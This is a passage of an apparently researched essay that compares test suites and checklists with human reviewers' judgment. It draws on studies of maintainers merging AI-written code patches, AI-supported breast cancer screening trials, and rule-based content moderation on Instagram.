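*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer classification, sorting reviewers' comments on open-source projects into ten categories. Functional correctness, robustness, error handling, compatibility, efficiency and security mostly concern how the program runs. The other four are testing, documentation, design and maintainability. Design covers how a change fits with other parts of the software, and maintainability includes consistency with the project's usual practices, so a reviewer can't judge either from the edited lines alone.

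### Eighteen tasks and no mergeable change

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with a reviewer's verdict on the same code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had already completed these tasks, taking 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests for their solutions. The researchers ran those tests, which the agent had not seen, on the agent's code. It passed all the tests for 38% of the tasks, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

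The researchers then picked one attempt at random from each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. None met that standard, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other quality problems, such as being hard to read. One also failed to do its main job correctly, which the tests had missed. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a task.

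One task shows how code can work and still need fixing. A family emoji looks like a single character, but a computer stores it as several joined characters, so JavaScript's built-in command for cutting text can split it. The agent had to write a function that cuts text only between visible characters. The table compares what the developers' tests checked with what the review found.

| Aspect of the change | Developers' tests | Review |
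|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, including emoji, negative positions and positions past the end of the text | 26 checks, all passed | No problem |
| Use of existing code | Not checked | Did not use the library's own function for counting visible characters |
| Conciseness | Not checked | Longer than the human version, with redundant checks on the types of the inputs |
| The agent's own tests | Not checked | Major parts not adequately covered |
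| Documentation | Not checked | Missing or below the project's standard |
| Formatting, linting and types | Not checked | Problems present |

METR judged the agent's code functionally identical to the human version and estimated it would take 15 minutes to fix. The tests could not have caught the unused counting function, because they check only what the new function returns. A maintainer would care about it because someone now has to look after two pieces of code that do the same job.

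In another task, the agent's function returned a list where the developer's version returned nothing. The tests did not cover this difference, and the reviewer thought the instructions did not specify what to return. So an agent's code can differ from a developer's without violating any standard, written or unwritten.

The sample is small. If half of all test-passing changes were good enough to merge, four failures in a row would still happen about one time in sixteen. The reviewers were researchers, not the projects' maintainers, and they passed a change only if it had none of five kinds of problem. Maintainers may be more lenient. Google, for example, advises reviewers to favour a change that improves the code even if it is imperfect. Both projects are also large and have higher standards for documentation and testing than many smaller projects.

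### Asking the maintainers

A larger METR study, published in March 2026, dealt with several of these weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a reported issue with the tests from the pull request that originally resolved it. An AI system is given the issue and the code, but not the tests, and has to write a patch, or set of edits. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems and decided whether they would merge each one. The patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

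The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had already merged. They weren't told which patches were human-written, and they accepted only 68% of those.

METR used this figure, 68%, to adjust the models' results. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the study divides 34 by 68 and reports 50%, meaning that the model did half as well as the merged human patches. The test score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. Averaged over the five models, the merge rate was 35 percentage points below the test score before adjustment and 24 points below it after. These gaps imply that roughly 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts.

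By this estimate, the maintainers' inconsistency accounts for about 11 of the 35 points. This assumes that every refusal of a human patch was a mistake, and that maintainers refuse equally good AI patches just as often. Some refusals may instead reflect changes in the project's standards since the patch was merged, in which case the adjustment is too generous to the models. The adjustment could also be too harsh, because maintainers may have accepted some of the old human patches only because they recognised them, which would make the maintainers look more consistent than they are.

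Most of the human patches that maintainers rejected were close to mergeable. Maintainers also rated each patch's progress towards something they could merge, and the human patches averaged 90%. The gap between models and tests was about the same when the researchers counted any test-passing patch rated above 80% as a success, so fussiness over final details can't explain the gap.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing patches that had passed the tests:

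- *Code quality.* The patch was long-winded, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.
- *Broken code elsewhere.* It resolved the issue but damaged another part of the project.
- *Failed core function.* It did not properly resolve the issue, or it had bugs.

Only the first reason is clearly outside what tests are for. The other two are failures that better tests could have caught, so part of the gap comes from incomplete tests rather than from standards that no test could check.

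The mix of these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that failed at their core function. Claude 4 Opus replaced many outright test failures with patches whose only fault was poor quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, even though the three models produced almost the same number of test-passing patches (61, 60 and 63, respectively).

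The gap can also be measured by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. METR is more confident that the difference is large than it is in the exact figures.

The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points at scikit-learn to 23 at Sphinx and 43 at pytest. This could be because each project has its own standard, but Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so it could equally be because the reviewers differed.

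METR does not claim that the models could not write mergeable code. Each agent had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, as the people who wrote the 47 human patches presumably had. The maintainers could not run tests or linters, so they may have refused patches for formatting problems that a project's own checks would have caught first. But they had instructions to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The evidence on whether the gap grows as models improve is weak, and it largely disappears if the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

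### When the tests are at fault

SWE-bench Verified, which the March study used and Monperrus relies on to show what coding agents can do, has itself drawn criticism. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

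Some of the tests were too narrow. In one problem, the task is a program that draws diagrams of code to show type information. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developer happened to choose and the description never mentions, so any solution that uses a different name fails. Other tests were too broad. One problem's description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

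The tests therefore reject some patches that maintainers would accept, as well as passing some that they would refuse. METR had assumed that patches that failed the tests were unmergeable. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 such patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample was not random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that wrong rejections are more common on hard problems. If so, the true gap between test scores and merge rates is somewhat smaller than 24 points, but only because wrong rejections partly offset wrong acceptances.

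OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, for example, could reproduce one human fix from a short hint. Seeing the answers in training inflates test scores, but it is unlikely to explain why maintainers disagreed with the tests, because a model that had memorised the human fix would produce a patch about as acceptable as the human one.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, some because their tests check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. Models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, not to define what any acceptable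 solution must do. Maintainers also read the code, so the tests never had to check everything that makes a solution acceptable.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The models in both merge studies are now old, and newer benchmarks are meant to cover more of what maintainers want. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one from June 2026, for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain. They spent over 40 hours on each task, partly defining what "mergeable" means in their project. The grading combines tests with rubrics on matters such as style, the quality of the agent's own tests and whether the change stays within its scope. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the maintainers' rubric also covers project conventions.

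The best model on the hardest tasks that month, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor. Stronger models have appeared since, and the score can't be compared with the merge rates from March because these tasks are much harder. The time spent on each task is more informative than the score. Maintainers can put much of their standard into words, but doing so for one task takes 40 hours, a full working week. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, can spend that long on tasks for a benchmark, but a project that receives dozens of pull requests a week could not do so for each one.

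Evidence from November 2026 covers hard-to-score work in general rather than merging code. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models are improving on both hard-to-score and checkable tasks, but still lag behind people on some hard-to-score ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives two examples. Models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

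Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that scored highest on its index of benchmarks. The gap may have narrowed for ordinary code, but it seems to remain wide where success is hard to define. Repeating the March study with current models would be much better evidence.

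*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers on real projects had merged 73.5% of the AI-written pull requests it studied, all of which reorganised existing code. This is far above the rates in METR's study, but people choose which AI-written changes to submit and can revise them after comments.

Merge rates are also a poor guide to quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' changes meant to make programs faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 made the program faster, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the change worked. A merge therefore doesn't show that anyone checked the claimed improvement, and human review sometimes let through changes that did not deliver it.

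Rejections can be equally misleading. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) studied 306 rejected fixes by AI agents and found that 17.3% had gone inactive and 5.9% had been overtaken by other work. Some reviewers also hold AI-written code to a different standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers whether they would accept a revision without asking for more explanation if it had passed all automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's revision than a person's, and only 21 were more willing. This could be prejudice or a reasonable response to having less information, since a reviewer often knows a colleague's habits and can assume that the colleague thought about side effects the tests don't cover. METR hides who wrote each patch, which removes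 both any prejudice and this information.

### What AI reviewers notice

If tests miss much of a maintainer's standard, an AI reviewer that reads the code might apply the rest. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether four such tools (Claude Code, Codex, Devin and the open-source PR-Agent) would raise the same concerns as the human reviewers of past pull requests.

The researchers turned each human comment into a small test, because two people can describe the same fault too differently for their wording to be compared. Each test failed on the original code and passed once the author had dealt with the comment. An AI tool then reviewed the original code, and a separate coding agent revised the code using only the tool's comments. If the revised code passed the test, the tool's comments had covered the human reviewer's concern well enough for the agent to act on it.

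The best tool, Claude Code, passed 32.1% of the 234 tests, and the worst, Codex, passed 20.1%. Together, the four tools passed 41.5%. They did best on robustness and functional correctness, and worst on documentation and design. On maintainability, they passed between 7.9% and 27.0% of the tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that robustness and correctness problems are usually visible in the edited lines, while the others depend on the wider project and on poorly documented conventions.

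In one case, a reviewer asked the author to detect Google's Colab service by reading the `COLAB_GPU` setting instead of the constant `IS_COLAB`, because the rest of the code used that setting. Neither version is wrong in general. A maintainer would see the inconsistency at once, but a tool that checked only the edited lines would miss it.

These percentages probably understate what the tools can do. Human reviewers score 100% only because the tests come from their own comments, and a second maintainer would not have raised all the same points either. Some tests also accept only one solution. In the PostHog project, for example, a reviewer wanted to replace a text field limited to 200 characters with an unlimited one. Claude Code noticed the limit too, but failed the test because it suggested raising the limit, which was a worse solution. Two people rated 92 of the tools' comments and found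 84% useful. The tools often made sound points that the human reviewers had not made, especially about unusual inputs and missing tests.

The researchers began with 1,313 human comments, of which a language model judged only 595 to be specific, actionable and verifiable. The discarded comments included thanks and requests for clarification, so not every one was a lost standard, but they also included concerns that no test could reliably confirm. Of the final 234 tests, 82% inspect the text of the code, often for a specific pattern, instead of running it. Such a test is easy to write once a reviewer has pointed out the problem, but much harder to write beforehand.

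### What a longer checklist would recover

Most of the faults in METR's first study involved *unlisted criteria*, such as documentation, formatting and adequate tests. These are easy to name, and METR notes that each failure might be easy to fix by pointing it out. A checklist should therefore recover much of this loss if something enforces it, such as a linter that blocks the merge. Adding another line to the prompt is less dependable. The agent's instructions already told it to run any linting steps the project had, but three of its four test-passing changes still had formatting or similar problems.

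Much of the missing outside context was easier to reach than Ruth's storm. The counting function and the Colab convention were both in the project's own code, which an agent can search. Zhang and colleagues recommend writing such conventions down in a file for agents to read. *Learning to Commit* (2026) tries to avoid that work by having agents draw lessons from a project's past changes. Both approaches should help with habits that are visible in the code, but not with a plan that the maintainers have discussed only in private. METR's first study can't show how much such private knowledge matters, because the researchers chose tasks that didn't need it.

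A longer checklist could make it harder to allow exceptions. The tests that require the name `get_annotation` already reject good solutions that use a different one, though a maintainer would see that the name doesn't matter. Each added requirement creates more chances to reject a good solution. AutoCommenter had the same problem with libraries that need command-line flags.

The difficulty in *weighing* is deciding how much a fault matters. The maintainers thought the old human patches were on average 90% of the way to being mergeable but refused nearly a third of them, so a small fault was sometimes, but not always, enough for rejection. A checklist that requires a perfect result on every item would reject many changes that a maintainer would accept, while one that adds up points might accept a tidy patch that breaks something important. Builders can treat a few faults as fatal and score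 the rest, as many rubrics do, but someone has to decide which faults are fatal in each part of the code.

Somebody has to keep the checklist up to date. METR expects that maintainers' standards may shift substantially as agents write and review more code. For example, if agents do most of the maintenance, maintainers may care less about whether people find the code easy to read. A checklist written from today's reviews would keep enforcing readability until a maintainer changed it.

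No checklist can replace answerability and teaching, and people are already providing less of both. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. Maintainers closed most of them without comment or review, and sometimes the only reason they gave was that the code looked AI-generated. They may be tired of explaining the same faults. But contributors can learn little from an unexplained rejection, and it leaves no record of the maintainers' standards for anyone who wants to add them to a checklist.

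## Medical second reads: whether the extra reader adds knowledge or noise

When a maintainer's judgment of a patch differs from the test suite's result, there is often no other evidence to show which was right. Breast screening is easier to study because when a radiologist and an AI system reach different conclusions about a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), a biopsy or follow-up over the next few years usually shows whether the woman had cancer. Researchers can therefore measure whether an extra reviewer adds knowledge or only noise.

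### Two readers and a panel

Most European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two specialists, usually radiologists, each examine every mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. When they disagree, a further reader or a panel makes the final decision, a step called arbitration in Britain and a consensus meeting in Sweden and Germany. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall.

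Double reading still misses cancers. Germany's programme found only about 70% of them between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The rest were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, often because the woman notices a symptom. Some interval cancers are too small to see at screening, while others are visible but overlooked. Counting interval cancers is the main way to learn about cancers that every reader and checker missed.

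An audit that predates the use of AI suggests that the second reader's contribution was modest. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, examined 5,635 disagreements that a third reader had settled at a screening service in the English Midlands. The third reader recalled 27% of the women involved, and 128 of them had cancer, 3.6% of all the cancers in the audit. A single reader would have flagged some of the 128 anyway, and if that was half, the second reader increased the number of cancers found by roughly 2%. Most of the disagreements seem to have been false alarms by one reader or the other.

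### Computer-aided detection

Radiologists have already worked with one generation of automated checks. Computer-aided detection software marked spots that resembled tumours or calcium deposits, and the radiologist looked at the marks after reading the image. American regulators approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for its use a few years later. By 2008 radiologists were using the software on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

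Large studies of computer-aided detection in mammography came late. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported on 43 American centres. After seven of them adopted the software, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear increase in cancers found. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without the software.

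Today's systems raise far fewer false alarms than older software did. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, cite a British study in which the older software made 1.59 false marks per examination. A reader who has to dismiss a mark or two on nearly every healthy woman's images will soon stop taking the marks seriously. The Google system they tested made 0.12 false marks per examination of a woman without cancer. The new systems also learn from large collections of labelled images, and they can score a whole examination, which lets a programme use the score to decide how many people should read the images.

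### The MASAI trial

Sweden's MASAI trial tested the use of AI scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only after examining the images themselves.

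*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with figures from the earlier paper and interval cancer counts from Lund University.

| Outcome | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
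| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and screening was no less accurate. The trial's main aim was to show that the rate of interval cancers would be at most 20% higher with AI, and it did. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the range of uncertainty runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

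The increase in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, which was 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%, in the AI group. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Because women were randomly assigned, about the same number in each group should have had cancer at the start. Apart from chance, the 65 extra cases must be cancers that ordinary screening would have found in a later round or that would never have caused trouble. Finding the first kind early may save lives, while finding the second kind leads to needless treatment, but both raise sensitivity. Even if the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its 76 extra detections would have raised sensitivity to 78%.

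Some evidence suggests the extra detections were useful. Most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the AI group did not have more of the lowest-grade ductal in situ cancers, the kind least likely to become dangerous. But *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

In MASAI, the AI replaced most second readings, but a radiologist still read every image. The remaining reader had help from the AI, which the two readers in the comparison group did not. The trial therefore shows that one radiologist with this system did at least as well as two without it. It does not show how well the system would perform without a radiologist.

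A Norwegian simulation gives some idea of what the first reader contributes. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* applied an AI system with the same 1-to-10 scale to 122,969 past examinations. Double reading had found cancer in 0.61% of them. That rate would have fallen to 0.60% if nobody had read the examinations scoring 1 to 5, and to 0.53% if nobody had read those scoring 1 to 9, a loss of about one detected cancer in eight. The choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal when no person reads the examinations that score below it.

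### AI as the second reader

Warren and colleagues tested replacing the second reader with an AI that read independently. They used mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres, of which 45,602 were suitable for the AI. For each woman, they combined the first reader's original decision with either the second reader's or the AI's. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases, following each centre's usual rules. None of this affected the women's care, and the researchers knew who had developed cancer over the following 39 months.

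After arbitration, the version with AI found 49.2% of the cancers and the version with two human readers found 48.0%. These figures are low because the total includes cancers that nobody found until the next screening round three years later. Specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% with two human readers. Replacing the second reader halved the number of initial readings but increased arbitrations by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that readers would still spend about 40% less time overall, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading and allowing for the women whose images the AI could not process.

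This is a smaller benefit than MASAI's. The first reader saw the AI's score in Sweden but made the decision without it in London, so the designs differ in how much the AI could influence that reader. The comparison is rough because the countries, the AI systems and the ways of counting cancers also differ. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, advises against pooling trials with such different research questions.

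### AI in everyday screening

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in Germany's screening programme, shows how radiologists used AI when they were free to choose. Two people still read every examination. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe a system that tagged 57% of examinations as normal with high confidence. It also had a safety net. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the system showed an alert and marked the suspicious area so that the radiologist could reconsider.

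With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. These figures are adjusted, which matters because the women were not randomly assigned. Some radiologists opened the AI software for examinations it had tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the others, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis. Some of the authors worked for Vara, which makes the system. Still, the results are in the same direction as MASAI's, and they cover 119 radiologists and five makes of X-ray equipment, compared with 16 radiologists and one make in MASAI.

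The safety net led to the recall of 541 women, 204 of whom had cancer. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had tagged as normal, 20 of whom had cancer. The radiologists therefore added knowledge to the AI's results, but they recalled about 95 women for each cancer they found this way.

### What arbitration panels dismissed

Arbitration panels in London could have used the AI's flags to find many more cancers early. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of interval cancers and 34% of cancers found in the next screening round, compared with 15% and 13% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 9% and 8% with AI, and to about 6% for both kinds of cancer without it. The panels dismissed the AI's flags for 93 women who had cancer.

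The panels also dismissed the AI's flags for 2,307 women who did not have cancer, or about 25 for each cancer they missed. Of the women whose AI flags they dismissed, 3.9% had cancer, compared with 20% of the women they recalled in that version of the process. So the panels were far better than chance at telling which flags to trust.

Many of the AI's correct flags were also unconvincing. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. The AI had marked only the cancer in 24 of them, the cancer and other areas in 20, and only the wrong place in 36. A panel that sees normal tissue in the marked area has a good reason to dismiss the flag, even if there is a cancer somewhere else.

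Panels may also trust an AI's opinion less than a colleague's. In a Stockholm study of 54,991 women, two radiologists and an AI system each read every mammogram, and a consensus meeting discussed any that at least one of the three had flagged. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the meeting recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. It recalled 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, and 22% of those recalled had cancer.

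Whether the meetings should have recalled more of the women flagged by AI depends on how many of the 1,800 women whose flags were dismissed had cancer, and the researchers were still waiting for that follow-up when they published. A high cancer rate among the recalled women is not enough to tell, because a panel that recalls only the most obvious cases will get a high rate whether or not the dismissed flags were any good. The researchers also suggest, in comments quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, that the AI may respond to signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, so a low recall rate need not mean that radiologists mistrust it.

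Radiologists in the MASAI trial often disagreed with the AI. They had instructions to recall women with scores in about the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues credit this discretion with keeping false alarms low.

### Earlier images and reported symptoms

Readers often have information that the AI lacks. The London panels could compare a woman's images with those from her previous screening, which Google's system does not analyse. Seeing no change since the last round may have falsely reassured them in some cases. Of the 93 women with cancer whose AI flags they dismissed, 75% had earlier images, compared with about 50% of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI version. The same comparison probably helped the panels reject many false alarms, so these figures don't show whether earlier images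 helped or harmed overall.

Automated checkers can take earlier images into account. Vara's system, for example, combines scores for the current and earlier images when both are available. But an AI can compete with radiologists without them. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, mentions a system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists without any earlier mammograms.

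Information about symptoms is harder to replace with better image analysis, because a woman may mention a lump that the mammogram does not show. In MASAI, 169 of the 1,110 recalls in the AI group were for reported symptoms, as were 180 of the 1,027 in the other group. Hernström and colleagues do not say how many of these women had cancer. A programme that stopped using human readers would need another way to act on such reports, though a question on a form might be enough.

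### An impression in half a second

Radiologists sometimes say that a mammogram looks wrong before they have found anything specific. Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this in a 2016 paper by showing radiologists mammograms for half a second. The radiologists could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones better than chance, equivalent to about 69% accuracy if half the mammograms were abnormal, but they could not say where the abnormality was. They also did better than chance when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one.

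The radiologists had knowledge they could not put into words. They were responding to something spread across the breast tissue, and they might not have been able to justify their judgment to a panel. But whatever they responded to was in the image, so a program that learns from images could learn it too.

The Google system may have learned something similar. Its detector proposes suspicious areas, and another component scores each area using information from all four images. The system marked at least one area in about 28% of women with interval or next-round cancers and 7% of women without cancer. In about half of the cancer cases it flagged, the marks were in the wrong place. This happened in roughly 14% of all women with these cancers, twice the false alarm rate among women without cancer. The overall appearance of the breasts may have raised the score of a harmless area, or women who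 later develop cancer may have more features that resemble it.

If a reader's overall impression carries real information, a system that recalls patients based on visible findings may waste some of it. A biopsy needs a specific target, but Warren and colleagues mention alternatives, such as earlier follow-up or additional scans, that wouldn't require a panel to agree on a location.

### Having information and using it well

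In an experiment reported in 2023, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments. The AI predictions did not improve them on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions helped when they were confident but made the radiologists less accurate when they were uncertain.

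The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view. They also treated it as independent of their view, though both came largely from the same image. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to have a radiologist use the AI. However, a panel of specialist radiologists decided the correct answers, so this experiment is a weaker test than a study that follows patients.

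MASAI's readers seem to have used AI much better. They had more practice with it, and they found out which of the women they recalled had cancer. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the readers may have learned from the feedback on their recalls, although the difference could also be due to chance.

What readers expect to find also affects their verdicts. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gave radiologists 758 past examinations, half of them from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had flagged 34% of these examinations. In the study, they flagged 59% without AI support and 46% with it. They found more of the cancers than the original readers had, but they also cleared far fewer of the healthy women. It makes sense to be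 more suspicious when cancer is common, so the difference isn't pure noise, but it means the verdict on an image depends partly on the other images in the set.

MASAI's designers used this tendency deliberately, showing radiologists the AI's score so that they would be more alert with high-scoring examinations and raise fewer false alarms with low-scoring ones. But in the German data, the AI's "normal" tag may have made some readers less careful. Among examinations with that tag, readers found 20 cancers in about 155,000 when at least one of the two readers was using the AI software, and 25 in about 107,000 when neither was. The cancer counts are small, and the groups were not randomly assigned.

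### Which parts were dispensable

These programmes largely did not need a second person's *weighing* of the image. They also largely did not need any *unlisted criteria* that person applied, because a system trained on images can use visual signs that nobody has named. Second readers may still have had some sound judgment that the AI missed, which would raise C in the lens model. In Stockholm, radiologists found 18 cancers that the AI had not flagged, but this took 623 recalls. MASAI's results, however, suggest that the AI added at least as much as the missing reader would have.

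The trials kept the other parts of the reviewers' judgment, so they could not show that those parts were dispensable. The remaining reader supplied *outside context* such as symptoms. Panels and readers made *exceptions* to the AI's flags, and without those exceptions there would have been far more false alarms. People also handled *revision*. Researchers who ran Google's system at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect care, found that its threshold needed resetting because the new images differed so much from the old ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). A radiologist still made every decision, which kept *answerability* in place. The trials did not measure *teaching*, or what readers learn from each other. They also did not test whether radiologists who read half as many images keep their skill, which was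 the concern raised by the colonoscopy studies.

Even the limited success with weighing may depend on knowing later outcomes. Vara's developers trained their system partly on biopsy results and used the next round of screening to confirm that examinations labelled normal were normal. A developer with only reviewers' verdicts would train the system to copy the reviewers, including their mistakes, and would have no equivalent of interval cancers to reveal what the reviewers and the system had both missed.

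The Stockholm figures show how misleading agreement with reviewers could be. Nineteen of the 1,886 flags raised only by the AI led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with nine of the 1,858 raised by a single radiologist. But the consensus meeting upheld 4.6% of the AI's flags and 14.2% of the radiologists'. If there had been no biopsies and the meeting's verdict had counted as the truth, the AI would have looked about a third as reliable.

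## Content moderation: whether written rules can cover context

Moderators decide whether a social media post breaks the platform's written policy. If the author objects, somebody may compare the post with the policy again, but there is no independent test of the decision like the biopsy that can show a radiologist and an AI system were both wrong about a mammogram. Large platforms have therefore tried harder than almost anyone to put reviewers' judgment into written rules.

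### From an aim to a classifier

Meta gives two reasons for restricting nudity on Facebook and Instagram. Some people "may be sensitive to this type of content", and the company wants to keep out nude images of children or of people who did not consent. Both reasons appear in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a January 2021 decision by the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who can overrule Meta on individual posts.

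The company turned these aims into a rule because thousands of moderators would interpret them differently. The rule bans "uncovered female nipples" and lists exceptions, including breast cancer awareness. It is easier to follow than the aims, but it applies whether or not a particular photograph would upset anyone.

Moderators also need definitions. In 2020 Instagram repeatedly removed photographs of the plus-size model Nyome Nicholas-Williams with her arms around her bare breasts. After a public campaign, the company allowed people to hug or hold their breasts but still banned squeezing, which it defined as "a grabbing motion with curved fingers" that leaves marks and clearly changes the breast's shape. Moderators can probably agree on whether fingers are curved, but a photograph can be sexual without curved fingers. Larger breasts also change shape more easily, so moderators who apply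 the definition may treat women of different sizes differently.

Facebook trained a classifier to identify nudity in photographs, but its policy also requires someone to decide whether the nudity has an accepted purpose. The evidence for that is often in a caption or in the words on an image.

A platform that uses an AI judge can put its whole policy in the prompt, including the exceptions and aims. Konstantina Palla and colleagues call this approach *Policy-as-Prompt* in a 2025 paper and warn that the verdicts can depend on the prompt's structure and formatting. A judge's verdict on one rule can also change when that rule is part of a larger set, which matters for a platform with dozens of rules. The prompt still leaves out whatever moderators learned from training sessions and from each other, unless somebody writes it down.

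### The Pink October post

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. A title in Portuguese explained its purpose. Its eight photographs showed symptoms, with labels such as "ripples" and "wounds", and five showed uncovered nipples. Facebook's nudity classifier removed the post.

The user appealed, but Covid-19 had reduced Facebook's capacity for human review. The company had said that not every appeal would reach a person. It learned of its mistake only when the Board took the case, and it restored the post in early December, more than a month after the campaign ended.

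The result depended on which version of the policy was applied.

| Version | What it contains | Result for this post |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's aims | Spare people who are sensitive to nudity; keep out non-consensual and underage images | Probably keep |
| Instagram's short guidelines | No nudity | Remove |
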